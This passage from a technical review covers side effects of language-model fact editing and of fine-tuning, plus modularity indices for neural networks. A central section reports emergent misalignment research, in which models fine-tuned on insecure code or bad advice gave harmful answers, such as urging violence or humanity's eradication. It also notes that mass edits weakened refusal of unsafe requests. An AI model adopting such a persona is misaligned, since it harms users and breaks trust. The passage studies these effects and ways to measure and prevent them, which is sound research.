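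Studies from 2024 found much more damage. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that GPT-J's performance on neighboring facts declined continuously as MEMIT edited one fact at a time. In *Moir*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe another 2024 result, in which one editing pass over less than 1% of a Llama model's weights reduced accuracy on other tasks to near zero.

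### Protecting a chosen set of facts

*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) addressed this problem by collecting the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and finding the directions in which those keys have almost no component. Multiplying any weight change by a projection matrix P restricts it to these directions, which leaves the values of the protected keys nearly unchanged. So many keys normally leave no direction completely free, so AlphaEdit accepts directions in which the keys' component is below a small cutoff, and the protected values can still change slightly.

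Apart from a term that limits its size, the change for one fact is

Δ = r (Pk\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀPk\*)

This is a practical version of an edit that holds other behaviors fixed. The denominator measures the part of the edited key not shared with the protected keys, and it corresponds to conditional evolvability. If the edited key has length one and an overlap of 0.95 with a single protected key, the denominator is 0.0975 and the weight change must be 3.2 times as large as it would be without the protected key, as in the earlier example with two behaviors.

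A larger change can do more damage elsewhere. Suppose a third, unprotected key is perpendicular to the protected key and has an overlap of 0.1 with the edited key. The edit changes the third key's output by 0.1r without the projection, and by 0.1r/0.0975, or about 1.03r, with it.

The table gives results for Llama 3 8B after 2,000 CounterFact edits. The score for edited facts is how often the model ranks the new answer above the old one. For neighboring facts, it is how often the model still ranks the original answer above the new one, so choosing between them at random would score 50%.

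| Method | Edited facts (%) | Same facts, reworded (%) | Neighboring facts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
| ROME | 64.4 | 61.4 | 49.4 |
| MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |

AlphaEdit was clearly the best of the three, but it still lost more than 21 points on neighboring facts. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, obtained almost the same scores. When they continued to 10,000 edits, performance was stable up to 3,000 but declined after about 5,000. AlphaEdit's advantage also varied across newer models, and making many edits reduced both general ability and the tendency to refuse unsafe requests.

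Estimates of the damage depend on the test. Fang and colleagues found no loss on six language tasks after 3,000 edits. Jeong and colleagues made 3,000 AlphaEdit edits to the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B, and its average score on five tests, including math and translation, fell from 62.1 to 25.5. Their locality score for AlphaEdit was only 15.8%, partly because they used a stricter criterion, which required the model's prediction to stay the same as before the edits.

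One reason for the disagreement is that AlphaEdit protects only what the chosen keys cover. Kwon and colleagues made 20,000 AlphaEdit edits to Qwen3-8B and tested it on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. The model solved 10.9% of them with a protected set from Wikipedia, whose articles contain little math or computer code. It solved 79.9% with a protected set from text it had generated itself, starting from single random tokens. General knowledge stayed near its original level with either set. The loss of math was therefore latent pleiotropy, like that of the yeast mutants in salt, and a developer who tested only general knowledge would have missed it.

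Protecting the broader set generally did not make edits less successful, which suggests that these layers had enough free directions for both protection and editing. The experiments covered only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

### Facts that ought to change

Some changes beyond the edited fact are desirable. If an edit moves a footballer to a club in another country, the player's league should change too, but the player's nationality should not. Researchers call both the desirable and the undesirable changes ripple effects. Such an edit targets a set of facts, and only changes outside that set are side effects.

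If a model always worked out the league from the club, changing the club would also change the league, an example of mediated pleiotropy. When the league stays the same after an edit, the model has probably stored it separately.

A single locality score may not distinguish the changes an edit should cause from those it shouldn't. Suppose an edit has ten related facts, of which five should change. If the score is the share of related facts that stay the same, a perfect editing method scores 50%, and one that updates nothing beyond the edited sentence scores 100%. Scoring only the five facts that should stay the same removes the penalty for correct updates, but the second method still scores 100% despite failing to update the other five.

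In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the two separately for five editing methods on GPT-J, four of which are shown here.

| Method | Facts that should change and did so correctly (%) | Facts that should have stayed the same but changed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 60.5 | 65.9 |
| MEMIT | 58.2 | 65.9 |
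| AlphaEdit | 66.8 | 71.2 |
| GLAME | 68.2 | 54.5 |

AlphaEdit made more of the wanted changes than ROME or MEMIT, but also more of the unwanted ones. It cannot protect a fact that shares the edited subject's key, such as the subject's nationality, because protecting that key would also block the edit. GLAME, which uses a graph of related facts to plan the edit, made the most wanted changes and the fewest unwanted ones. A method can therefore propagate edits better without causing more damage, although GLAME still altered more than half of the facts it should have left alone.

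### Adding a separate memory

Some editors leave the original weights unchanged and store new facts in an added memory, which the model uses when a question seems related to them. *MedKIT* (Thede, Atri and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with weight editing on findings from cancer trials. The researchers applied 283 updates from 2025 onward, in 48 weekly batches, to five models of about 4 or 8 billion parameters. Each update states whether one treatment is better than, worse than or no different from another for a particular condition. To measure spillover, the researchers asked the models about a different condition within the same group of cancers.

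MEMIT and AlphaEdit caused large losses on these neighboring facts and broad losses of general ability. Three methods with an added memory, GRACE, MEMOIR and WISE, had almost no effect on neighboring facts, though WISE reduced general competence by about 10%. MEMIT and AlphaEdit, which edit the weights, were also worse at the intended task. Accuracy on the updated comparisons rose by 21 points with MEMIT and fell by 9 with AlphaEdit, while it rose by 46 with GRACE and 60 with MEMOIR.

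GRACE avoided spillover partly because it had little effect. Its gain fell to 0.5 points when the researchers reworded the question, probably because the new wording did not trigger the stored answer. MEMOIR kept a gain of 51 points on reworded questions but only 14 when the two treatments appeared in reverse order. Its gain was 48 points right after an update, but it lost 32 of those points as more updates arrived. A separate memory can therefore protect the original weights while the new facts stored in it still interfere with one another.

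The weight editors may have done so badly because of the kind of facts involved. Thede and colleagues repeated the test for four methods, using facts that change, taken from the online database Wikidata. The table gives changes in percentage points, averaged over two models. SEEKR is a fine-tuning method that also replays earlier examples.

| Method | Updated fact | Reworded question | Question that needs several facts | Neighboring facts |
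|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | +75.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MEMOIR | +52.2 | +38.1 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| MEMIT | +38.1 | +22.8 | 0.0 | −1.9 |
| SEEKR | +41.9 | +20.2 | −1.9 | −0.9 |

Here MEMIT caused no more spillover than MEMOIR. The cancer updates may have been harder to keep apart because they involve many similar treatment names and only three possible answers. None of the four methods helped with questions that require combining the new fact with others, so although their side effects were small, they also failed to produce the wanted consequences.

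### Predicting which facts will change

If leaks depend on overlapping keys, leaks should be more likely between facts with similar internal representations. *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos* (Baser, Yildiz and colleagues, 2026) tests this with CLaRE, a method that computes the cosine similarity between two facts' activations. It uses the activations at the subject's last token, in the last layer that causal tracing identifies as important.

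The researchers compared how well CLaRE and GradSim predict an edit's effect on other facts. GradSim measures how similar two facts' gradients are over the whole model. For each of three models, the researchers selected 1,000 pairs of facts and edited one fact in each pair using five editing methods. They then measured how far the other fact's logits moved and how much the log-probability of its original answer changed. The rank correlation between predicted and actual changes was between 0.70 and 0.92 for CLaRE, and between 0.31 and 0.69 for GradSim.

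Cosine similarity predicts the side effects of weight edits well because the leak from an edit is proportional to the overlap between keys. It predicted the side effects of steering poorly because steering pushes every token in the same direction, whatever the token represents. GradSim also includes irrelevant gradients, from many weights that these editors never change.

CLaRE's correlations are probably higher than a developer would see with ordinary pairs of facts, because the researchers chose pairs that covered a wide range of effect sizes. Neither of their measures distinguishes correct changes from incorrect ones. Huang and colleagues found that unwanted changes became more common as keys got closer, while wanted changes were most common at moderate closeness. A similarity score can therefore help a developer choose which facts to protect or retest, but someone still has to decide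 which of them should change.

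## Narrow training with broad effects: emergent misalignment

Editing a fact mostly disturbs facts with similar internal representations, but fine-tuning can also change behaviors that seem unrelated to the training data. The best-known case is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to do one harmful thing starts to behave badly in general.

### Insecure code and unrelated questions

Betley and colleagues reported the effect in *Emergent Misalignment* in 2025 and in *Nature* in 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. For example, it suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and argued for eradicating humanity.

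A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment but above 50 for coherence. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight selected questions, compared with 6% on 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had preregistered. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that Betley and colleagues picked the eight afterward because they showed interesting behavior.

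The effect was weaker in an open-weight model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, where Betley and colleagues found a misalignment rate of 4.7%. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) repeated the recipe and found that 6.6% of coherent answers to the eight questions were misaligned.

Betley and colleagues also trained models on secure code, and on the same insecure code requested for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared in both cases. Learning to write the flawed code is therefore not enough to cause the effect, and the reason for writing it seems to matter too.

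### Two explanations

One explanation is that the model has an internal variable for the kind of speaker it is writing as. An answer that hides a security flaw is evidence of a careless or malicious author, so training on such answers shifts this variable, and every other answer depends on it. If the kind of speaker counts as a behavior, this is mediated pleiotropy, because training changes the speaker, which then changes the answers. If the target behavior is only writing insecure code, the code and the other bad answers share a cause, and an editor might still be able to change one without the other.

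The other explanation involves no such variable. The weight changes that help the model write insecure code also happen to affect other behaviors, which is horizontal pleiotropy. The two explanations predict different results.

| Test | Shared speaker variable | Overlapping weight changes |
|---|---|---|
| Present the same code as course material | Little misalignment, because the request explains the flaws | Similar misalignment, unless the new requests greatly change the gradients |
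| Block the few directions that represent the speaker | Little misalignment | Little difference, because the overlaps run through many other directions |
| Spread the same amount of bad data over more subjects | More misalignment, because bad advice on many subjects says more about the speaker | No extra misalignment |
| Train on different harmful subjects | Similar patterns of bad behavior | Patterns that depend on the subject |

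Nadaf also treats a link that exists before training as evidence for the speaker variable. But gradients can overlap before training too, so such a link doesn't distinguish between the explanations.

The course-material result favors the speaker variable, but Nadaf did not reproduce it when fine-tuning Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for models trained on the course version. The expected difference appeared only in the direction of the first training step, which favored misaligned answers more for insecure code than for the course version on 69% of the groups of test prompts. This difference was only about 7% of the push toward misaligned answers that the two versions shared. Relative to its size, a training step on harmless chat pushed more strongly toward misaligned answers than a step on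 insecure code did.

### Removing the speaker from the activations

Nadaf then tested the speaker variable directly. To find it, Nadaf had the unmodified model generate a response and then process that response twice, once with a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with a prompt describing the speaker as carefully cautious. Because the response was identical both times, the difference in activations reflected the description of the speaker.

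Nadaf collected these differences for four subjects, including code, and used singular value decomposition to find the four main directions for each. Each resulting subspace had four of the 5,120 available dimensions. The average overlap between subspaces was 0.513, on a scale where 1 means identical, compared with about 0.0008 for random subspaces. About 82% of the shared part lay outside a similar subspace for writing style.

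If the columns of U are perpendicular directions of length one that span the speaker subspace, the following step removes it from the activations h:

h ← h − UUᵀh

Nadaf applied this step throughout fine-tuning on bad advice. The rate of broadly misaligned answers was 27.7% without the step and 0.0% with it. Removing a random subspace of the same size left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the speaker directions to the original model, without any fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time, while adding a random vector of the same size produced none.

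Both results favor the speaker-variable explanation. If the broad effect came from many separate overlaps in the weights, removing a few directions should not have stopped it.

But the removal also eliminated the narrow behavior, as the share of answers that followed the bad advice in the training data fell from 90.2% to zero. The model may have failed to learn the bad advice, in which case the absence of side effects is little evidence of how they normally arise. Nadaf also measured the narrow behavior with the same alignment scores, so part of the fall was automatic, because anything that makes all answers look harmless lowers the measure. The injection result does not have this problem.

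Removing the directions only after training, while the model was answering, eliminated about 36% of the misalignment. The speaker subspace may therefore be only one of several mechanisms by which a trained model produces bad answers, although removing the directions after training may also be a weaker intervention.

Nadaf next applied the same projection to the gradients. For a matrix W that writes into the model's running activations, this means replacing the gradient ∇W with

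∇W − UUᵀ∇W

Training then cannot change what W writes directly along the speaker directions. Broad misalignment was about the same with the projection (26.6%) as without it (26.7%). The model still learned most of the narrow behavior, with 81.9% of answers following the training data.

The null result does not clearly favor either explanation. It counts against the simplest version of the speaker account, in which training writes the new speaker straight into those directions. But the changed weights could write to other directions, and later layers could turn that output into the new speaker. The null result also does not show that horizontal overlap causes the misalignment. The comparison with the activation experiment, which trained seven types of weight matrix, is imperfect because this experiment trained only two. For editing, the result suggests that protecting a direction in the weights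 may not protect the behavior that depends on it.

Spreading the bad data over more subjects gave weak support for the speaker variable. With the total amount of text fixed, training on four subjects at once raised the log-probability of misaligned answers by about 128 units, compared with about 116 for merging four separately trained models and about 115 for training on a harmless mixture. But when Nadaf also accounted for the change in the probability of good answers, the merged model scored as more misaligned than the jointly trained one. The judge's ratings also showed no reliable increase from one subject to four.

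All of these results come from one model. Drake and Eberstadt got a very different result by steering rather than projecting. They pushed a smaller Qwen model away from its misalignment direction while training it on bad medical advice, and misalignment rose from about 24% to 50%. Random pushes of the same size did not raise it. Training can compensate for a constant push, and the model may learn to overcompensate, whereas a projection removes the direction however the weights change.

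### One persona or several

Other evidence also suggests that different fine-tunes use some of the same components. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) ranked the attention heads, the separate units within each attention layer, by their role in misalignment. Three of the five highest-ranked positions were the same in every fine-tune.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, steered single features that a sparse autoencoder had found in four models. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks activations into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Steering one feature in Gemma 3 27B, related to requests for an "evil" assistant, raised misalignment to 62%, compared with at most 35% from fine-tuning on harmful data. Steering randomly chosen features had almost no effect.

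However, the successful features did not all produce the same persona. In Gemma 2 9B, one led to declarations about ruling the world and another to rigid moral rules about gender. The features that caused the most misalignment were not always the best ones to suppress in a misaligned model. Several related variables would fit these results better than a single one.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, make a stronger case against a single evil persona. For each of 822 prompts, they measured how far the original model's activations were from their average on the training prompts. The fine-tuned model's answers tended to be more harmful on prompts closer to the training data. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. When they instead told the original models to be evil, harmfulness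 had no consistent relationship with distance.

This resembles how editing one fact affects others in proportion to how much their keys overlap, so it fits the horizontal explanation well. It doesn't rule out a speaker variable, because the model could learn to write as a bad speaker mainly in contexts like those it was trained on. But it is evidence against a switch that changes every answer equally.

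Li and colleagues also found that misalignment directions from models trained on medical and financial advice were similar, with a cosine of 0.77, while those for medical advice and insecure code were nearly perpendicular. In a model trained on bad medical advice, removing its own direction lowered misalignment from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction instead raised it to 15.3%. Rewriting training data from advice to code, or the reverse, without changing the content reduced misalignment by about half on average. So the directions an editor should protect depend on the training data, including its format.

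If one variable controlled all the bad behaviors, models with the same overall rate of misalignment should show similar patterns of behavior. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* with eight models, 13 harmful datasets and eight behaviors, such as deception, sycophancy and discrimination. The misalignment rate on Betley and colleagues' eight questions accounted for about 60% of the variation in these patterns. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behavior, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible increase. Many pairs were fine-tuned from different original models, which may explain some of the differences. Still, the results suggest that the behaviors have a large shared component but also depend substantially on the model and data.

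### Narrow and general solutions

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) showed in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* that a model can learn a narrow behavior without the broad misalignment, which matters to anyone trying to edit one behavior without changing others. After ordinary fine-tuning on bad medical advice, however, their model gave bad answers to about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. Adding good advice on other subjects did not separate the two, because the amount needed to remove the general misalignment also reduced bad medical advice to less than 5% of answers.

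They succeeded by adding a penalty to the loss:

L(θ) = L_med(θ) + λD(θ)

L_med is the loss on the bad medical advice. D measures how far the model's word probabilities on other subjects differ from the original model's, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With a strong penalty, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general questions.

A weaker penalty could appear to work just as well, but when Soligo and colleagues scaled up the weight changes learned under it, general misalignment appeared. This is another case of latent pleiotropy. It suggests that a developer can exaggerate an edit to look for side effects too weak to show at its normal strength.

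Soligo and colleagues compared the narrow and general solutions on two measures:

- **Efficiency** is how low the training loss gets for a given size of weight change. The general solution reached a lower loss with a smaller change. The narrow solution did not catch up even at its best size.
- **Stability** is how slowly the loss rises when noise disturbs the solution. They replaced the learned change x with √(1 − ε²)x + εy, where y is noise perpendicular to x and ε is the amount of noise. The narrow solution's loss rose faster at every noise level.

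A model that had learned the narrow solution went back to the general one when training continued without the penalty. These results held for a steering vector and for two sizes of LoRA, a method that limits how complex the weight change can be.

The larger weight change is expected under conditional evolvability, since holding other behaviors fixed usually requires a longer edit. The higher loss needs another explanation. One possibility is that the narrow solution has to classify each question as medical or not, while a model that always gives bad advice does not. If the narrow solution assigns a 95% probability to a medical question being medical and lowers the probability of bad advice to match, the loss on that answer rises by −ln 0.95, or about 0.05. If it assigns only 5%, the loss rises by about 3.

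In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for a narrower solution without a penalty by varying the learning rate schedule during training on risky financial advice. No schedule gave meaningfully better alignment at a similar or lower training loss. Across models and datasets, misalignment mostly increased as the training loss fell.

The fine-tuning method can matter more. LoRA adds a product of two thin matrices, BA, to each weight matrix. The number of columns in B, called the rank, limits how many independent directions the change can use. In Drake and Eberstadt's tests on Qwen2.5-32B, misalignment from insecure code fell from 10.4% at rank 1 to 1.3% at rank 64. It was 0.3% with full fine-tuning, which can change every weight independently. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a low-rank change has too little capacity for a solution specific to the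 task, so it uses the existing persona.

More freedom to change the weights did not always prevent misalignment, as full fine-tuning on bad medical advice still produced about 22% misalignment. The rank effect also did not appear in the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions, where training on insecure code caused little misalignment at any rank.

Stopping early may also help. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models during training and looked for the last one that was not significantly more misaligned than a model trained on secure code. On average, that copy had already learned 93% of the insecure-code skill. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, it came from step 8 of 40. They may have missed small effects, so early stopping may leave some misalignment. Their result is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' if the training loss keeps falling after a model has learned the task, as the model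 becomes more confident in the harmful answers.

### Reasons for doubt

Many of the reported misalignment rates are low enough for the scoring method to matter. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored the same answers with different judges and different treatment of scores exactly at the threshold, and the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on harmless data expressing unpopular aesthetic preferences, after which 5.9% of coherent answers were misaligned. A rate of a few percent after harmful training therefore means little without a comparison to a model trained on harmless data and scored the same way.

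Emergent misalignment appears in some models, but far from all, when they are compared with a control. Schreiber and Goldstein tested GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models on 240 unfinished sentences. They counted a model as affected only if training on insecure code made it significantly worse than training on secure code. GPT-4o was affected, but only two of the open-weight models were affected in both training runs, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship between model size and the effect, but their models had at most 70 billion parameters and most of their datasets did not involve code.

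The questions can hide the effect as well as exaggerate it. In Domingues and colleagues' tests, models trained on insecure code had an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on the original eight questions. Yet their measure of discrimination rose by 0.18. The measure is

Δ_b = (r′_b − r_b) / (1 − r_b)

where r_b and r′_b are the rates of behavior b before and after fine-tuning. If the rate was 50% before, for example, an increase of 0.18 takes it to 59%.

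Response length is another possible source of error. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on bad financial advice and then on good advice. The model seemed to recover after only 40 examples of good advice and then to resist further bad training. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. With lengths matched, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and the model could become misaligned again. The study did reproduce the original misalignment, so length is more of a problem for claims that the damage is easy to undo than for claims that it occurs.

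Fine-tuning can also make a model less capable, and a judge may mistake a confused answer for a harmful one. Domingues and colleagues checked knowledge, math and instruction-following separately. Ministral-3-14B had the largest increase in bad behavior and lost 6.7 percentage points of capability, so some of its apparent misalignment may be confusion. But Llama-3.3-70B had the second-largest increase and lost only 1.7 points.

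Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, likewise found no detectable loss of general knowledge in four models trained on insecure code, even though their alignment scores fell sharply. But when the models played assigned characters, their answers to the same question became less consistent. On the paper's measure, consistency fell by an average of 75% after training on insecure code and 60% after training on secure code. Much of this damage therefore comes from fine-tuning itself, and a test of general knowledge would not detect it.

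## Modularity indices and what they show in trained networks

In the experiments on steering, fact editing and fine-tuning, researchers found side effects by changing a model and measuring what else changed. It would take less work to inspect a network beforehand, find groups of units that belong together, and confine each edit to one group. Network scientists and biologists use several indices to measure how distinct such groups are.

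### Scores for connections

The most common index, Q, treats a network as a graph, in which nodes stand for units and edges for connections. Mark Newman and Michelle Girvan introduced it in 2004 in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*. For a division of the nodes into modules,

Q = Σ_s [ l_s / m − (d_s / 2m)² ]

Here m is the number of edges in the whole graph, l_s is the number inside module s, and d_s is the sum of the degrees of the module's nodes, where a node's degree is its number of edges. The first term is the share of edges inside the module. The second is roughly the share that would fall inside it if edges joined nodes at random and each node kept its degree.

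For example, two triangles joined by one edge have seven edges in all. Each triangle contains three of them, and its nodes have degrees of 2, 2 and 3, which add up to 7. With each triangle as a module,

Q = 2 × [3/7 − (7/14)²] = 6/7 − 1/2 ≈ 0.36

Q can't exceed 1 − 1/k for a division into k modules, so its maximum for two modules is 0.5. The index Béna and Goodman used for their two-part network is a special case of Q, for two equal halves that are each fully connected internally.

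The connections in a neural network differ in strength, so researchers usually replace the number of edges with the sum of the weights' absolute values. Studies of neural networks often use another index, the normalized cut:

n-cut = Σ_i W(X_i, rest) / vol(X_i)

W(X_i, rest) is the total weight of the connections leaving module X_i, and vol(X_i) is the sum of its units' weighted degrees. A lower n-cut means more distinct modules. Each triangle has one edge leaving it and a volume of 7, so the n-cut is 1/7 + 1/7 = 2/7, or about 0.29. Dividing by the number of modules gives the average share of a module's connections that lead out of it, which is 14% here.

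### Scores for traits that vary together

Q and the normalized cut describe structure. To study variational modules, biologists start instead from the covariances or correlations between traits.

The eigenvalue-variance index measures integration, the overall strength of the links among traits. If λ_1 to λ_n are the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix of n traits, the index is

I = Σ_i (λ_i − 1)² / [n(n − 1)]

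The index I equals the average squared correlation over all pairs of traits, so it is 0 when no traits are correlated and 1 when all are perfectly correlated. In the earlier example of two traits with a correlation of 0.6, I is 0.36. The participation ratio of a correlation matrix contains the same information, because for n traits it equals n / [1 + (n − 1)I].

The covariance ratio tests a proposed division of the traits into two sets:

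CR = √[ B / √(W_1 W_2) ]

B is the sum of the squared covariances between the two sets. W_1 and W_2 are the sums of the squared off-diagonal entries within each set's own block of the covariance matrix. A ratio well below 1 means the links are mostly within the sets.

If 20 behaviors form two sets of ten, with correlations of 0.6 within each set and 0.2 between the sets, I is about 0.19 and CR is about 0.35. If every pair had a correlation of 0.44 instead, I would still be 0.19 but CR would be 1.05. Only CR distinguishes two modules from behaviors that are all equally correlated. But CR requires the researcher to choose the sets before looking at the correlations, because choosing them afterward would lower the ratio even if there were no real modules.

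### Searching for modules inflates the score

Researchers rarely know a network's modules in advance, so they search for the division with the highest Q. This search finds apparent modules even in random networks. Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral, in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, give the example of 200 nodes in which each pair has a 2% chance of a link. Dividing the nodes at random into seven equal modules leaves about eight links inside each one. The best division typically has about 36 links per module, which gives a Q of about 0.49. With so many possible divisions, some have far more links within modules than average by chance.

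Some random networks score even higher. Lichev and Mitsche showed that in a large random network where every node has three links, the highest Q almost certainly lies between 2/3 and 0.8, according to *The modularity of random graphs on the hyperbolic plane* (2021). That is about twice the score of the two triangles, whose modules are obvious.

A raw score therefore means little without a null model, a set of randomized networks for comparison. Comparing the best division with random divisions of the same network does not solve the problem. McDiarmid and Skerman (2025), in *Modularity and random graphs*, show that random divisions have an average Q below zero, so this comparison is likely to give a false positive. *Community detection in graphs* (2009) describes a better method, which is to rewire the edges at random many times and repeat the search each time. The result is a z-score:

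z = (Q_max − average Q_max of rewired networks) / standard deviation of their Q_max

The null model must also match the network's density. The highest Q of a random network is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the average number of links per node, so removing 90% of the links raises it about threefold. This matters because researchers often prune neural networks, deleting the smallest weights, before looking for modules.

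Even a score that passes this test may not reveal which units belong together. McDiarmid and Skerman prove that, in a network with m edges, the best division never splits a separate piece that has fewer than √(2m) edges. The two triangles and their link have seven edges. If they are a separate piece of a network with 25 or more edges, the best division puts them in one module. In a network with a billion connections, the limit is about 44,700 edges.

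Good, de Montjoye and Clauset (2009) found in *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts* that a network typically has an enormous number of different divisions with nearly the highest modularity score. This is a serious weakness for editing, because an editor needs to know which units to change.

### Trained networks compared with shuffled ones

*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) was an early study of clusters in trained networks' weights. Its researchers trained small image classifiers with four hidden layers of 256 units, pruned 90% of the weights, and used an algorithm to divide each network into four clusters with a low n-cut. They then shuffled the weights within each layer and ran the algorithm again, repeating both steps 320 times per network. The table gives average n-cuts for ten networks per dataset.

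| Training images | Trained networks | Shuffled versions | Networks with a lower n-cut than all 320 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 1.88 | 1.99 | 10 of 10 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 2.00 | 2.04 | 7 of 10 |
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 2.06 | 2.00 | 1 of 10 |

Untrained networks with random initial weights had n-cuts between 2.3 and 2.45. By comparison, the average trained network looks modular on every dataset. But most of the difference comes from pruning, which leaves a sparse network that is easier to divide. Networks trained on random images with random labels learned nothing, yet pruning lowered their average n-cut from 2.34 to 2.09. Shuffled versions of these pruned networks had almost the same average, 2.08.

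Shuffling changes only the arrangement of each layer's weights, so it is the better test of whether training has organized the connections. By that test, the Fashion-MNIST networks clearly had some organization, but five of the ten CIFAR-10 networks were harder to divide than all of their own shuffled versions. The CIFAR-10 networks also classified poorly, with a test accuracy of about 42%.

A statistically clear difference can still be too small to help someone edit a network. In the Fashion-MNIST networks, an average of 47% of a cluster's connection weight led outside it, compared with 50% after shuffling. The paper describes the trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

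Clusters also don't have to correspond to meaningful tasks. In another experiment, ten networks memorized arbitrary labels for 3,000 random images, and each had a lower n-cut than all of its shuffles. Clustering therefore seems to accompany learning even when the data has no structure.

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, extended the work to larger image classifiers. Six networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, were reliably more clusterable than 99 of 100 shuffled versions. Medium-sized networks trained on CIFAR-10 usually were not clearly more clusterable than their shuffled versions unless they were trained with both pruning and dropout, which switches off random units during training.

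Filan and colleagues also tested whether separate subtasks produce clusters. They placed two images side by side and trained networks to add the two class numbers, keeping only the last digit of the sum. One part of such a network could process the left image and another the right. They also trained networks on pairs from the same class, where one image is enough to give the answer. The networks trained on mixed pairs were more clusterable relative to their shuffles than the same-class networks were, but no more clusterable in absolute terms.

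### Reused and duplicated subtasks

Instead of starting from clusters, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, chose a task and looked for the weights it needs. They froze a trained network and learned a mask that keeps or removes each weight:

w′_i = w_i b_i

where b_i is 1 or 0. The mask's training loss is the loss on the chosen task plus a penalty, α Σ l_i, where a higher l_i makes the mask more likely to keep weight i. The penalty removes weights that the task does not need.

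In one experiment, networks received four numbers a, b, c and d and had to compute a + b and c + d, keeping only the last two digits of each sum. A network could use fewer weights by sharing one adder between the two sums, but these networks learned addition separately for each. When the researchers removed all the weights that the mask had kept for a + b, an ordinary feed-forward network's accuracy fell to 20% on a + b but was still 94% on c + d. In an LSTM, a network that works through its input in steps, the figures were 2% and 100%.

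Because of this duplication, an editor could change one sum without affecting the other, but would have to find both copies to correct an error in addition itself. The same may be true of a fact or habit that a language model has learned separately in different contexts.

When Csordás and colleagues trained networks to add or multiply the same pair of numbers, the two operations shared more weights in the input and output layers than in the layers between them. Across the experiments, sharing depended more on whether tasks used the same inputs and outputs than on whether they required the same calculation. If this holds for language models, two different responses to the same kind of request may be harder to separate than similar responses to different kinds of request.

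Spare capacity probably encouraged the duplication. In another test, networks learned a series of image tasks that differed only in how the pixels were scrambled. The researchers reserved the weights that each task used and left the rest free for the next task. Later tasks reused few of the reserved weights until the free weights ran out. A language model that stores more features than it has neurons may have less room for separate copies.

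### Grouping units by their activity

Researchers can also group units that behave alike, regardless of how they are connected. Neuroscientists do this with recordings of brain activity. However, *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* points out that correlated activity is limited evidence of function, and that the main alternative is to study the effects of lesions.

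Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, compared several definitions of "alike" in 249 small networks trained on handwritten digits. Some were based on inputs, such as the covariance of two units' activations across images:

S_ij = |cov(h_i, h_j)|

Some definitions were based on inputs and others on outputs, such as whether small changes to two units would move the network's answers in the same direction. For each definition, the researchers searched for the grouping of units with the highest Q. Input-based definitions mostly produced similar groupings, as did output-based ones, but the groupings from the two families had little in common.

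The output-based groups are more relevant to editing because side effects depend on what a unit influences. Two units that respond to the same images may still affect different answers.

Lange and colleagues also found that dropout greatly increased Q, apparently because it made units within a group behave almost identically. A higher Q can therefore reflect redundancy rather than a division of labor. The same effect may explain why dropout produced more clusterable weights in the earlier studies.

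In language models, the evidence for modules in the weights is weaker. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, measured the share of a layer's squared weights that lies inside clusters:

C = (sum of squared weights inside clusters) / (sum of all squared weights)

With two clusters in a CIFAR-10 network, C was 0.6, compared with the 0.5 expected from random clusters. Results for Pythia-70m, a small language model, were similar. This modest difference probably overstates how organized the networks are, because the baseline was a random division of the same network rather than a search for clusters in shuffled weights.

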